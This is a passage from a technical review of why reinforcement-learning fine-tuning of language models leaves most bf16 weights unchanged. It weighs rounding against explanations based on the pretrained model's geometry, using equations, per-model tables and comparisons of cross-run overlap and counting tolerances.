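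Rounding also fits the way the changes are scattered. It acts on each weight separately, so it should leave a few changes in almost every matrix. *SparseRL-Sync* found roughly this pattern. Only 5 to 6 percent of the model's tensors (the matrices and vectors that hold its weights) had no changed value in a given update. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. Even so, 98 percent of the expert tensors changed in every one of ten consecutive updates.

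The pattern also holds for other models and algorithms. *SparseRL-Sync* found at least 98 percent of bf16 values unchanged from the first update on in models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Ruan and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO and OPO, two RL algorithms that differ from it mainly in the baseline they compare an answer's reward with. On Qwen3-8B, between 0.93 and 1.06 percent of the bf16 values changed per step under all three. The rounding view predicts this similarity if the learning rate, the optimizer and the number format stay the same. The share varied more between models, from about 1 percent for the Qwen3 models to 2.56 percent for Llama3-8B.

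### From one step to a whole run

The threshold argument applies to a single step, but Mukherjee and colleagues measured endpoint sparsity, which compares the weights before and after training. How far the argument extends to a full training run depends on where the optimizer writes its updates.

In pure bf16 training, the effect extends to the whole run, because absorbed updates never accumulate. Rounding can therefore produce high endpoint sparsity without RL, and Singh found evidence of this in SmolVLA, a small robot-control model whose standard training recipe stores most of the trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy. Singh compared six weight matrices in each of 40 public fine-tunes, all trained at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, with those in the original model. In the median fine-tune, 22 percent of the values matched the original bit for bit. Only 0.1 percent matched in a model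 trained from scratch, so chance agreement cannot account for the result. According to Singh, another study of small language models found that 77 to 98 percent of the weights stored in bf16 never changed during full fine-tuning.

With fp32 master weights, the argument is weaker, because small updates add up. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a weight near 0.01 whose updates all pointed the same way would round to a new value at the eleventh step. Real updates are smaller and less consistent. Gao and Gao estimate that at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight drifting at a typical speed crosses a rounding boundary every 50 to 200 steps. But the RL run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero lasted more than 8,000 steps, long enough for a weight drifting at that speed to cross dozens of boundaries, and 86 percent of its weights still counted as unchanged.

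The rounding view can therefore explain endpoint sparsity in mixed precision only if the net movement of most weights over the whole run also stays below half a bf16 spacing, or about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight. Rounding would hide that movement, but it would not explain why it was so small.

Judging by the per-step figures, something besides the spacing also seems to keep the number of changes low. If the master weights were eventually spread evenly across their cells, the chance that a step changes a bf16 value would be the step size divided by the spacing. For the median weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a step of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, that is about 2.5 percent, and it is higher for smaller weights. But in the mixed-precision run on that model, fewer than 0.6 percent of the values changed per step. Either the typical step was well below the learning rate, or most master weights stayed close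 to the middle of their cells. Miahi and Belilovsky suggest that both happened. Gradients that keep changing sign would cause both.

Some of the changes at each step also fall on weights that had changed before, which slows the growth in the total number of changed weights. In the GRPO run of *SparseRL-Sync*, the share of changed positions that had changed in an earlier update rose from about half at the start to between 72 and 77 percent by the tenth update. If the positions were random, the overlap would be at most about 7 percent. The researchers attribute the overlap to a persistent group of frequently updated weights, but rounding could also produce part of it. A master weight that has just crossed a rounding boundary is still close to it, so a small step back changes the bf16 value again. The bf16 values around small weights are also closer together, so these weights cross boundaries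 more often.

Gao and Gao also cite a comparison of the two copies from a study of on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from other models' assessments of its own samples. In that study, 97 percent of the fp32 master weights changed, but only 7 to 11 percent of their bf16 copies did. Gao and Gao do not say how many steps this covers, though the bf16 figure is well above the usual 1 percent or less for a single step. If the bf16 figure covers many steps, it suggests that most bf16 values can stay the same even when small updates have time to accumulate.

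SFT results are the hardest to explain by rounding alone. Zhu and colleagues counted the bf16 weights left unchanged by two successive training stages of one model. The SFT stage, which turned Qwen-1.5B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, left 2.8 percent of the weights unchanged. The RL stage that followed, which produced NV-ProRL-v2, left 36.3 percent unchanged. Both stages used the same format and counting rule, so the difference must come from the size of the updates or from how consistently they point in one direction.

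## The view that rounding reveals a real pattern in where updates land

Rounding alone cannot explain why SFT changes nearly all of a model's bf16 values while RL changes far fewer. In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed that the pretrained model steers RL updates towards some weights and away from others. They call this a "model-conditioned optimization bias" and regard the sparsity as a surface effect of it. Their work concerns RL with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one.

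### The three-step theory

The theory has three steps, which Zhu and colleagues call gates. The first is a limit on how far one update can move the model's output distribution. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, whereas SFT pulls the model towards answers from an outside source, which may be far from its own. When training includes a KL penalty, the ideal new policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. They prove that a small step towards this ideal moves the model by at most about the KL divergence between the ideal and the current policy.

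DAPO has no KL penalty, so the argument there relies on clipping. If the new probability of every token stays within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of the old one, the divergence is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for small steps. Clipping does not guarantee that the probabilities stay in this range, because it only removes the incentive to move further.

They then turn the limit on outputs into a limit on weights. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

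$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F \Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the weights. A direction with a large response is a high-curvature direction. If the divergence is at most $K$, and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses, then

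$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}\,(1+o(1)).$$

The result assumes that the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, that $K$ is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, and that $\mu$ is greater than zero. The last assumption matters most. With $K = 0.0005$, an update can be only about 0.003 long in a direction with curvature 100, but about 0.3 long in a direction with curvature 0.01. The limit is therefore loose in the low-curvature directions that RL should use according to the theory. It also applies to the total length of a single step's update, so it does not imply that only a few weights change.

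The second step concerns where the update goes. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves each weight matrix with a few dominant directions, and that an update with a small KL budget tends to avoid them. To find these directions, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix $W_0$ as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of decreasing strength:

$$W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W_0^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

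Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the low-rank reconstruction $W_0^{(k)}$. The principal weights are the positions where this reconstruction has its largest absolute values, for example the top half. A principal weight can still be small in the original matrix, because the discarded terms may cancel most of its reconstructed value there.

Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a stand-in for high curvature, since measuring curvature directly would take too much computation with long answers. They base this on an earlier study of SFT, in which disturbing the principal weights sharply reduced reasoning performance.

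Their theorems for this step show that a small update barely changes a matrix's leading singular directions or its singular values. These theorems hold for any update of that size, including a random one, so they don't prove that RL avoids principal weights. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, similarly note that the guarantees depend on assumptions about local curvature and the spectrum of the weights.

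In the third step, rounding to bf16 hides the small updates outside the regions that RL mainly changes, so an uneven but dense update looks sparse.

### The argument from fp32 optimizer states

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision is not the sole cause of the sparsity. Their training framework, verl, keeps the optimizer states in fp32, so small updates accumulate, and steady ones would eventually change most bf16 values. They conclude that the lasting sparsity requires a consistent bias in where RL makes its larger changes.

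The argument rules out permanent loss of small updates as the explanation for these runs, but it does not establish steering, because the net movement could also be small everywhere. Zhu and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-weight model for 1,280 optimizer updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If nothing steered those updates, and each had a random sign and the size of the learning rate, about 60 percent of weights near 0.01 would end the run at the bf16 value they started with.

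Published models also show very small net weight changes. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the length of each training stage's update as a fraction of the length of the whole weight vector. In five Olmo-3 models trained by RL directly from the pretrained base, this fraction was 0.06 to 0.15 percent. A weight must move by 0.2 to 0.4 percent to change its bf16 value, so an evenly spread update of this length would leave most weights of typical size unchanged.

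In the same model family, SFT moved the weights by 15 to 16 percent, at least a hundred times as far as RL did. This difference matters for Zhu and colleagues' other finding that RL rotates the leading singular directions much less than SFT does. They found this in several models, including a pair based on Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores. But models with similar scores can have updates of very different sizes, and a much smaller update should cause less rotation wherever it lands.

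### Overlap between separate runs

The most important evidence for a stable pattern comes from comparing update masks. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data or algorithms. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one.

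In the thirteenth layer, the average overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 if each run had changed random positions. For the query matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If all runs changed the same number of weights, this means that about 73 percent of the positions changed in one run also changed in another, a clear but moderate excess over the 60 percent expected by chance. Two of the five models, NV-ProRL and NV-ProRL-v2, are versions of the same model trained on the same kind of data, so they may not be independent.

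The changes also form stripes. In the query, key and value matrices of a transformer's attention layers, most runs changed many weights in certain rows and few in others. In the attention output matrix, the stripes ran along columns. Within a single run, the same rows and columns stood out after 240, 720 and 1,200 optimizer updates, although the total number of changed weights grew. Zhu and colleagues found similar stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

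Mukherjee and colleagues had already found overlap in the runs behind their subnetwork view, though they measured it differently, as the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60.5 percent, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. In other comparisons, the overlap was 1.8 times the chance level when only the data differed and 2.6 times when the seed, data and algorithm all differed. They see this as a sign that the pretrained model has a partly transferable structure. Yet even when only the seed differed, about 40 percent of one run's changed weights did not change in the other, so the subnetwork is far from fixed.

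### Principal weights and small weights

Zhu and colleagues compared the update masks with two masks computed from the pretrained model, one marking its principal weights and one marking its smallest weights, to find out which positions recur. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. Most of the principal weights that changed were also small. When they excluded these, the overlap between the updates and the principal weights fell much further.

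They interpret the result as evidence that RL avoids high-curvature regions. They found the same mismatch between changed and principal weights in models trained to act as agents and in models trained on human preferences with DPO and SimPO.

But rounding would also produce this pattern, because small weights cross rounding boundaries more easily. Gao and Gao calculate that the share of bf16 values changing per step is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. A weight of 0.001 is therefore about ten times as likely to change as a weight of 0.01. Principal weights tend to be large, because the low-rank reconstruction approximates the original matrix. Excluding the small ones leaves those that rounding is most likely to keep unchanged, so the overlap should fall even if fp32 updates are the same size everywhere.

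Zhu and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They say small weights change often because tiny updates can change them more easily, and they count weight size as one feature of the pretrained model's geometry. The disagreement is about whether anything besides weight size determines where the visible changes fall.

Shiromani's experiments show that rounding can create a pattern in a bf16 update that is absent from the fp32 updates. Shiromani compared SFT and DPO runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B that used the same data and seed, with and without fp32 master weights. At low learning rates, the runs without master weights concentrated their changes on weights to which the model's outputs were especially sensitive. The matching runs with master weights did not. Shiromani attributes the difference to rounding, which let only small weights move. This effect should be weaker when training uses master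 weights.

Singh shows how much of such a pattern can be predicted before training when a run has no master weights. The sizes of the released weights are enough to calculate the minimum share of weights that an update of a given size cannot change. In SmolVLA, for example, an update of $10^{-5}$ cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004, and 88 percent of the weights in the part of the model that generates actions are larger than that. Two fine-tuning runs with updates of $10^{-5}$ would therefore leave the same large weights unchanged, whatever they were trained to do.

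Rounding explains the stripes less easily, because it acts on each weight separately. Stripes would appear if some rows contained smaller weights than others, which is plausible in a trained network, or if some rows received larger or more consistent updates, as the steering theory predicts. The maps of changed positions do not distinguish these possibilities, but comparing them with the average weight size in each row could.

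### How much overlap weight size alone would produce

Both groups calculate chance levels by assuming that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change. Rounding makes that assumption wrong, since small weights should change more often in every run. None of these papers calculates how much overlap this would produce, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

Suppose that the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. In each run, every weight moves by a random amount from another bell curve, which is the same for all weights and independent between runs. A weight's bf16 value changes if the movement exceeds a fixed fraction of the weight's size. Nothing in this model steers updates towards any weight. If the two runs have update sparsities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the share of weights that stay unchanged in both is

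$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\sin\frac{\pi s_1}{2}\,\sin\frac{\pi s_2}{2}\right).$$

The share that changes in both runs is this number plus $1 - s_1 - s_2$. The table compares the resulting estimates with the published overlaps. Its last row uses a figure from *Sparsity Curse*, the study of merging RL-trained models, for two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Comparison | Measure | Observed | Every weight equally likely to change | Estimate from weight size alone |
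|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, query matrix | Jaccard overlap | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Zhu and colleagues, output matrix | Jaccard overlap | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, two seeds | share of either run's changes | 60.5% | 36.7% | 63% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, two datasets | share of the Tulu-data run's changes | 26.7% | 14.6% | 33% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, two datasets | share of the PRIME-data run's changes | 67.1% | 36.7% | 83% |
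| Mukherjee and colleagues, DPO and PRIME | share of the DPO run's changes | 59.1% | 23.0% | 75% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, DPO and PRIME | share of the PRIME run's changes | 33.2% | 12.9% | 42% |
| *Sparsity Curse*, two 7B models | share of all weights | 11.5% | 3.3% | 10% |

Weight size alone could account for about four fifths of the excess overlap in the two matrices from Zhu and colleagues. For the runs of Mukherjee and colleagues, the estimates are higher than the observed values. One reason may be their tolerance of $10^{-5}$, which hides many changes in very small weights.

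The estimates are rough because real weights do not follow an exact bell curve, bf16 spacing changes in jumps, and Adam does not move all weights by amounts from the same distribution. The small remaining excess in Zhu and colleagues' data could reflect steering or errors in the model. But the comparison shows that an overlap well above the usual chance level is only weak evidence for a special subnetwork.

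### The rotation and head-permutation test

Zhu and colleagues also tried to test the cause of the overlap directly. They altered the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function it computes, then trained it with RL and checked whether RL updated the same positions as in an ordinary run.

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which collects information from earlier tokens. The value matrix determines what information each head collects, and the output matrix $W_O$ combines the results. Zhu and colleagues multiplied both matrices by an orthogonal matrix $R$, a rotation that preserves lengths and angles. If $C$ is the combined result of the heads before the output matrix, the two rotations cancel:

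$$(CR)(W_O R)^\top = C R R^\top W_O^\top = C W_O^\top.$$

A second intervention reordered the heads in all the attention matrices, which also leaves the layer's output unchanged. Layer 20 received both interventions, and layer 25 received only the rotation.

In these two layers, the overlap with the ordinary run fell to about chance level, but it stayed high in all the others. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry produces the bias. The result does rule out explanations based only on the training data or on fixed positions in the matrix, since neither changed.

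However, the weight-size explanation predicts the same result. Each entry of a rotated matrix is a weighted sum of several old entries, so a position that held a very small weight before the rotation may hold a large one afterwards. Updates at different positions would then survive rounding.

The rotation also preserves much of the geometry that the theory relies on. The singular values stay the same, and the high-curvature directions rotate with the weights. But the rotation changes how these directions line up with individual entries, and both the mask of principal weights and the mask of small weights depend on that alignment.

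Reordering the heads is even less informative. It moves each weight to another position without changing its value, so the overlap at the original positions would fall under either explanation. If the researchers first put the mask back in the original order, the overlap would return under both. The test therefore shows that the pattern depends on the particular weights, but not whether their size or their curvature matters.

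### Whether separate runs move weights in the same direction

Two runs can change the same weights in different directions, but update masks do not record direction. *Sparsity Curse* compared the directions of the updates in two pairs of RL models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. In nearly every layer, the two updates in a pair were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

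In the 7B pair (last row of the table above), 11.53 percent of all weights changed in both models, including 5.60 percent that changed in opposite directions. About half of the shared changes therefore had opposite signs, as expected if the signs were random in each run. The weight-size explanation predicts this combination of shared positions and unrelated signs.

The finding does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' claim about where updates land, because two runs could favour the same region and still move differently within it. But it does make the overlap harder to interpret as a set of weights that RL must adjust in a specific way. *Sparsity Curse* suggests that each run finds its own "shortcut" through weight space. Orthogonal updates can still interfere with each other. A simple average of the two 7B models scored 82.4 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, below both models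 and below the 86.0 percent of their starting model.

In the same paper, the result differs for DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two 1.5B models trained on mathematics and code. 18.45 percent of the weights changed in both models, and 1.92 percent changed in opposite directions, so the signs agreed for about nine in ten of the shared changes. Weight size cannot explain this agreement, which could be evidence of real steering. But the same team trained both models, so the models may share data or part of their training history. Both are also among the five models that Zhu and colleagues compared, which is another reason to doubt that those five runs were independent.

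### Whether RL avoids high-curvature directions

Shiromani measured curvature, which Zhu and colleagues had inferred to be low from principal weights. Shiromani calculated how much a small movement along each training update changes the model's output distribution, and divided this by the effect of a random movement of the same size. The ratio was 388 to 1,508 for updates from RL with verifiable rewards in models with 7 to 8 billion weights, compared with 5.4 to 5.7 for SFT.

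The ratio falls as SFT moves further from its starting point, and the SFT updates were much larger, which explains part of the gap. When Shiromani compared RL updates with SFT updates of the same size, the RL ratios were still 1.2 to 4.5 times as high. These comparisons used different base models, so the exact factors are uncertain, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that RL takes a low-curvature route while SFT takes a high-curvature one.

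A weaker version of the theory, in which RL avoids the few directions with the highest curvature, remains possible. Random directions in a space with billions of dimensions have very little effect on a model, so almost any useful update will have a much higher ratio. An RL update could therefore have a ratio in the hundreds and still avoid the highest-curvature directions. Showing this would require comparing RL updates with those directions instead of random ones.

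Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, found a pattern that differs from "off-principal" learning. During alignment training, updates to the query and key matrices were concentrated in the principal directions of their inputs, meaning the directions in which those inputs vary most. Zhu and colleagues use "principal" for directions of the weights themselves, so both findings could be true. On one checkpoint, the same pattern appeared under every training objective Ruscio and Thompson tried, which suggests that a stable pattern in where updates land need not be specific to RL.

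### Measurements that would separate steering from rounding

Researchers could test whether weight size explains the overlap between runs by comparing only weights of similar size. They could sort the weights into narrow size groups, each with a single bf16 spacing, and calculate the overlap within each group. If size explains the overlap, the overlap within each group should fall to the level expected by chance for that group. If the pretrained model influences updates in some other way, some weights should still change more consistently across runs than others of similar size.

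This comparison needs only published bf16 checkpoints, so it could use the five models that Zhu and colleagues studied. Researchers could also apply it to the rotation test, by checking whether the positions that change after the rotation are simply the ones that now hold small weights. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) compares rules for choosing which weights to keep fixed in fine-tuning. It applies the rules with explicit masks so that the results don't depend on rounding, which tends to freeze large weights anyway.

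A more direct test would be to save the fp32 master weights and measure how far each one moved over the whole run. If steering is real, the same weights should move furthest in separate runs, and principal weights should move less than other weights of equal size. If rounding and weight size produce the entire pattern, principal and other weights should move about the same distance in fp32.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They stored the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in fp32 and estimated each weight's Fisher value, which measures how much changing that weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. Before RL began, the 1 percent of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4 percent of the 1 percent with the largest gradients, compared with 1 percent by chance. After 1,000 training steps, more than 70 percent of these high-Fisher weights were still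 in the top 1 percent by Fisher value.

This is evidence of a lasting pattern that bf16 storage did not create. But it differs from the pattern Zhu and colleagues describe, because the largest gradients fall on the weights to which the model's outputs are most sensitive. The 47.4 percent figure may also be partly due to sampling noise, since gradient estimates are noisier for weights with high Fisher values and so are more likely to be large by chance.

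Adam also cancels out much of the difference in gradient size between weights, so the size of a weight's gradient is not a reliable measure of how far the weight moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers expected gradients at a fixed point in training, and that extending it to accumulated weight changes would require accounting for gradient noise, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule.

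## How the counting rule changes the result

Researchers disagree about how sparse RL weight updates are partly because they count different things. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$, while Zhu and colleagues use a tolerance that grows with the size of the weight. That choice alone can change the measured sparsity of a single model by almost 30 percentage points. Miahi and Belilovsky compare weights between consecutive optimizer steps instead of across whole runs, which changes the result even more.

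### Fixed and relative tolerances

Zhu and colleagues count a weight $w$ as unchanged if its new value $\hat w$ satisfies

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3}\,\max(|w|, |\hat w|).$$

For bf16 values, this rule gives the same answer as a bit-for-bit comparison. Two different bf16 values always differ by at least 1/256 (about 0.39 percent) of the larger one, so they are never within 0.1 percent of each other.

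This equivalence does not hold in finer formats. Neighbouring FP16 values are less than 0.1 percent apart, so the rule would miss the smallest changes FP16 can store. In FP32, it would miss a weight of 0.01 that had moved by ten Adam steps of $10^{-6}$ each. A bitwise comparison would detect both changes.

The fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ detects every change to large weights but misses some changes to small ones. Above $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are at least $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ apart, so any change exceeds the tolerance and the two rules agree. Between about 0.001 and 0.002, the spacing is $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$, so the fixed rule misses a move to the next value. For smaller weights, it can miss moves across many values. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a move of 128 bf16 values, but the fixed rule still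 counts it as unchanged.

If small weights are spread evenly around zero, the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky measured suggest that roughly 6 to 13 percent of the weights in their five models are below 0.002 in magnitude. The fixed rule is therefore least reliable for the weights that change most easily in bf16.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the fixed rule can also count changes that did not happen. Their example is a pair of weights, 1024.001 and 1024.002, which differ by more than $10^{-5}$ but round to the same bf16 value. This cannot happen when both checkpoints are in bf16, because the format has no values between 1024 and 1032. The only error the fixed rule can make between bf16 checkpoints is to miss changes, which overstates sparsity.

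### How much the tolerance matters

Mukherjee and colleagues report the update sparsity of twelve models at several tolerances in an appendix. The strictest tolerance, $10^{-8}$, is almost equivalent to a bitwise comparison, because neighboring bf16 values are that close together only for weights below about 0.000002 in magnitude.

| Model after RL | Algorithm | Unchanged at $10^{-8}$ | Unchanged at $10^{-6}$ | Unchanged at $10^{-5}$ |
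|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 76.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 87.6% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta 7B | ORPO | 73.2% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha 7B | ORPO | 50.4% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 71.8% | 73.1% | 96.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 52.5% | 53.2% | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 75.3% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
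| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | SimPO | 71.0% | 71.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3 Base 8B | SimPO | 79.5% | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | SimPO | 59.4% | 60.3% | 89.1% |
| Mistral Base 7B | SimPO | 62.6% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

For eight of the models, the strictest tolerance lowers sparsity by less than 8 percentage points. For the other four, all derived from Mistral 7B, the drop is 24 to 30 points. The share of changed weights rises from 4 to 28 percent in the Eurus 7B model and from 19 to 48 percent in the Math-Shepherd model.

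These models are so sensitive to the tolerance because many of their weights are small. A bf16 weight can change by $10^{-5}$ or less only if its magnitude is no larger than about 0.002, so at least 24 to 30 percent of the weights in the four models must be that small. The two ORPO models also come from Mistral 7B, but their results hardly depend on the tolerance, which suggests that training moved most of their changed weights by more than $10^{-5}$.

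The headline claim that RL changes 5 to 30 percent of weights therefore depends on the tolerance. At $10^{-8}$, the share of weights changed ranges from 12 to 50 percent across the twelve models. The ranking also changes. Eurus 7B has the sparsest update at $10^{-5}$ but only the sixth sparsest at $10^{-8}$, so differences between models under the fixed rule partly reflect the sizes of their weights.

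### Results under the stricter rule

Zhu and colleagues applied their relative rule to 15 training stages, three of them SFT.

| Starting model | Model after training | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder | GRPO | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Archer-Code | GRPO | 52.5% |
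| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | GRPO | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | Reinforce++ | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhu and colleagues' own run | DAPO | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B, SFT version | SFT | 18.8% |
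| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B, RL version | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B | DAPO | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

Under the stricter rule, every RL stage still left far more weights unchanged than any SFT stage, although most of the RL figures are lower than in the original study.

The counting rule probably accounts for little of the drop, although Zhu and colleagues say the lower figures show the need for a rule suited to bf16. All the models in their table belong to the Qwen family, and the one model trained from Qwen in the earlier appendix, Eurus-2 7B, lost less than 2 points under the strict tolerance. The five RL models with 1.5 billion weights, at 36 to 54 percent, are well below that model's 75 percent, so differences in training are a more likely cause. NV-ProRL-v2, for example, was trained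 for more than 3,000 steps.

The size of the contrast between RL and SFT also depends on whether one compares the shares of unchanged or changed weights. In Klear-Reasoner-8B, the GRPO stage left 69.5 percent of weights unchanged and the SFT stage left 0.6 percent, a ratio of more than a hundred. The shares of changed weights were 30.5 percent for RL and 99.4 percent for SFT, a ratio of about three. Zhu and colleagues describe RL's sparsity as an order of magnitude higher than SFT's, but for the Qwen3-14B pair it is less than four times as high.

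### Why 99 percent per step fits with 40 to 90 percent over a run

Each step of an RL run leaves about 99 percent of bf16 values unchanged, while a whole run leaves roughly 40 to 90 percent unchanged. These figures are compatible because different steps can change the same weights, and later steps can reverse earlier changes.

Miahi and Belilovsky also compared models several steps apart. Even after eight steps, more than 98 percent of bf16 values were the same as at the start. If each step had changed a different 1 percent, only about 92 percent would have been the same. Many of the changes must therefore have affected the same weights or reversed earlier changes.

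The PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed shows the same thing over a longer period. In an average interval between checkpoints, 7 percent of the weights changed. Over 20 intervals, that adds up to an average of 1.4 changes per weight. But only about 28 percent of the weights ever changed, so each of those changed in about five intervals on average.

The bell-curve model that gave the estimates of overlap between runs also shows how sparsity should fall with the length of a run when the optimizer keeps fp32 master weights. For a median weight of 0.01, the weights have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.0148. A weight's bf16 value changes once its master weight has moved by about 0.28 percent, the average distance from the middle of a rounding cell to its edge. If the movements have standard deviation $s$, the share of weights that keep their starting values is

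$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{0.0028\,\sigma}{s}\right).$$

If a typical step is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half a common RL learning rate, then $s$ is $5 \times 10^{-7}\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ steps in random directions. If each weight keeps moving in one direction, $s$ is $5 \times 10^{-7}N$.

| Steps since the start | Unchanged if directions are random | Unchanged if directions are constant |
|---|---|---|
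| 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 44.1% |
| 1,000 | 76.8% | 5.3% |
| 8,000 | 47.6% | 0.7% |

Both columns start at 99.2 percent. After 1,000 steps, the random column is in the usual range for RL and the constant column in the usual range for SFT. The difference comes entirely from how consistently each weight moves.

Updates in real RL runs can be sparser than the values in the random column. Miahi and Belilovsky found more than 98 percent of weights unchanged after eight steps, at a higher learning rate than the one in the model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, although that figure uses the fixed tolerance. Either the steps in these runs were smaller than in the model, or they cancelled each other out more than random steps would.

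The per-step and whole-run figures can also differ widely without master weights. Singh's SmolVLA runs left at least 79 percent of bf16 weights unchanged at each measured step, while 40 public fine-tunes at the same learning rate left a median of 22 percent unchanged over the whole run. Steps vary in size, and a single large step is enough to change a weight. According to Singh, 11.6 percent of the weights were too large for any step at that learning rate to change, and all 40 fine-tunes left more than this share unchanged.

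High per-step sparsity is not specific to RL either. In *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, Shang (2026) continued the pretraining of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and rounded its weight matrices to an 8-bit format after every update. About 99.7 percent of the weights stayed the same at each update. When Shang reset Adam's running averages to zero, the unchanged share began at 96.8 percent and returned to 99.7 percent within 64 updates. About ten times as many weights changed at first with the same model, data and number format, probably because Adam's first steps after a reset are close to the full learning rate.

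### Rounding and the rank of an update

The near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in RL updates also depends on how one counts. To see how rounding can raise the rank, take a matrix with three sizes of weight:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.005 & 0.01 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.005 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.02 & 0.005 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Assume that each master weight starts at the nearest bf16 value, and that training adds $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to all nine. All the rows of this update are the same, so its rank is 1. The weights of 0.005 need to move by only about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to reach a new bf16 value, so they jump by a full spacing, $3.05 \times 10^{-5}$. The weights of 0.01 and 0.02 need to move by about $3.05 \times 10^{-5}$ and $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$, so they stay the same. In units of $10^{-5}$, the two updates are

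$$\Delta W_{\text{fp32}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{bf16}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.05 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3.05 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bf16 update leaves two thirds of the weights unchanged and has rank 3, the maximum. Anyone who saw only the bf16 files might conclude that training had moved only three weights, each independently of the others.

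Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, estimated how much this matters in published models. Rounding adds an error to each matrix, and rounding alone cannot create a direction stronger than the strongest direction of that error. Altaf simulated the error to find this limit, then counted the directions of the real update that exceeded it.

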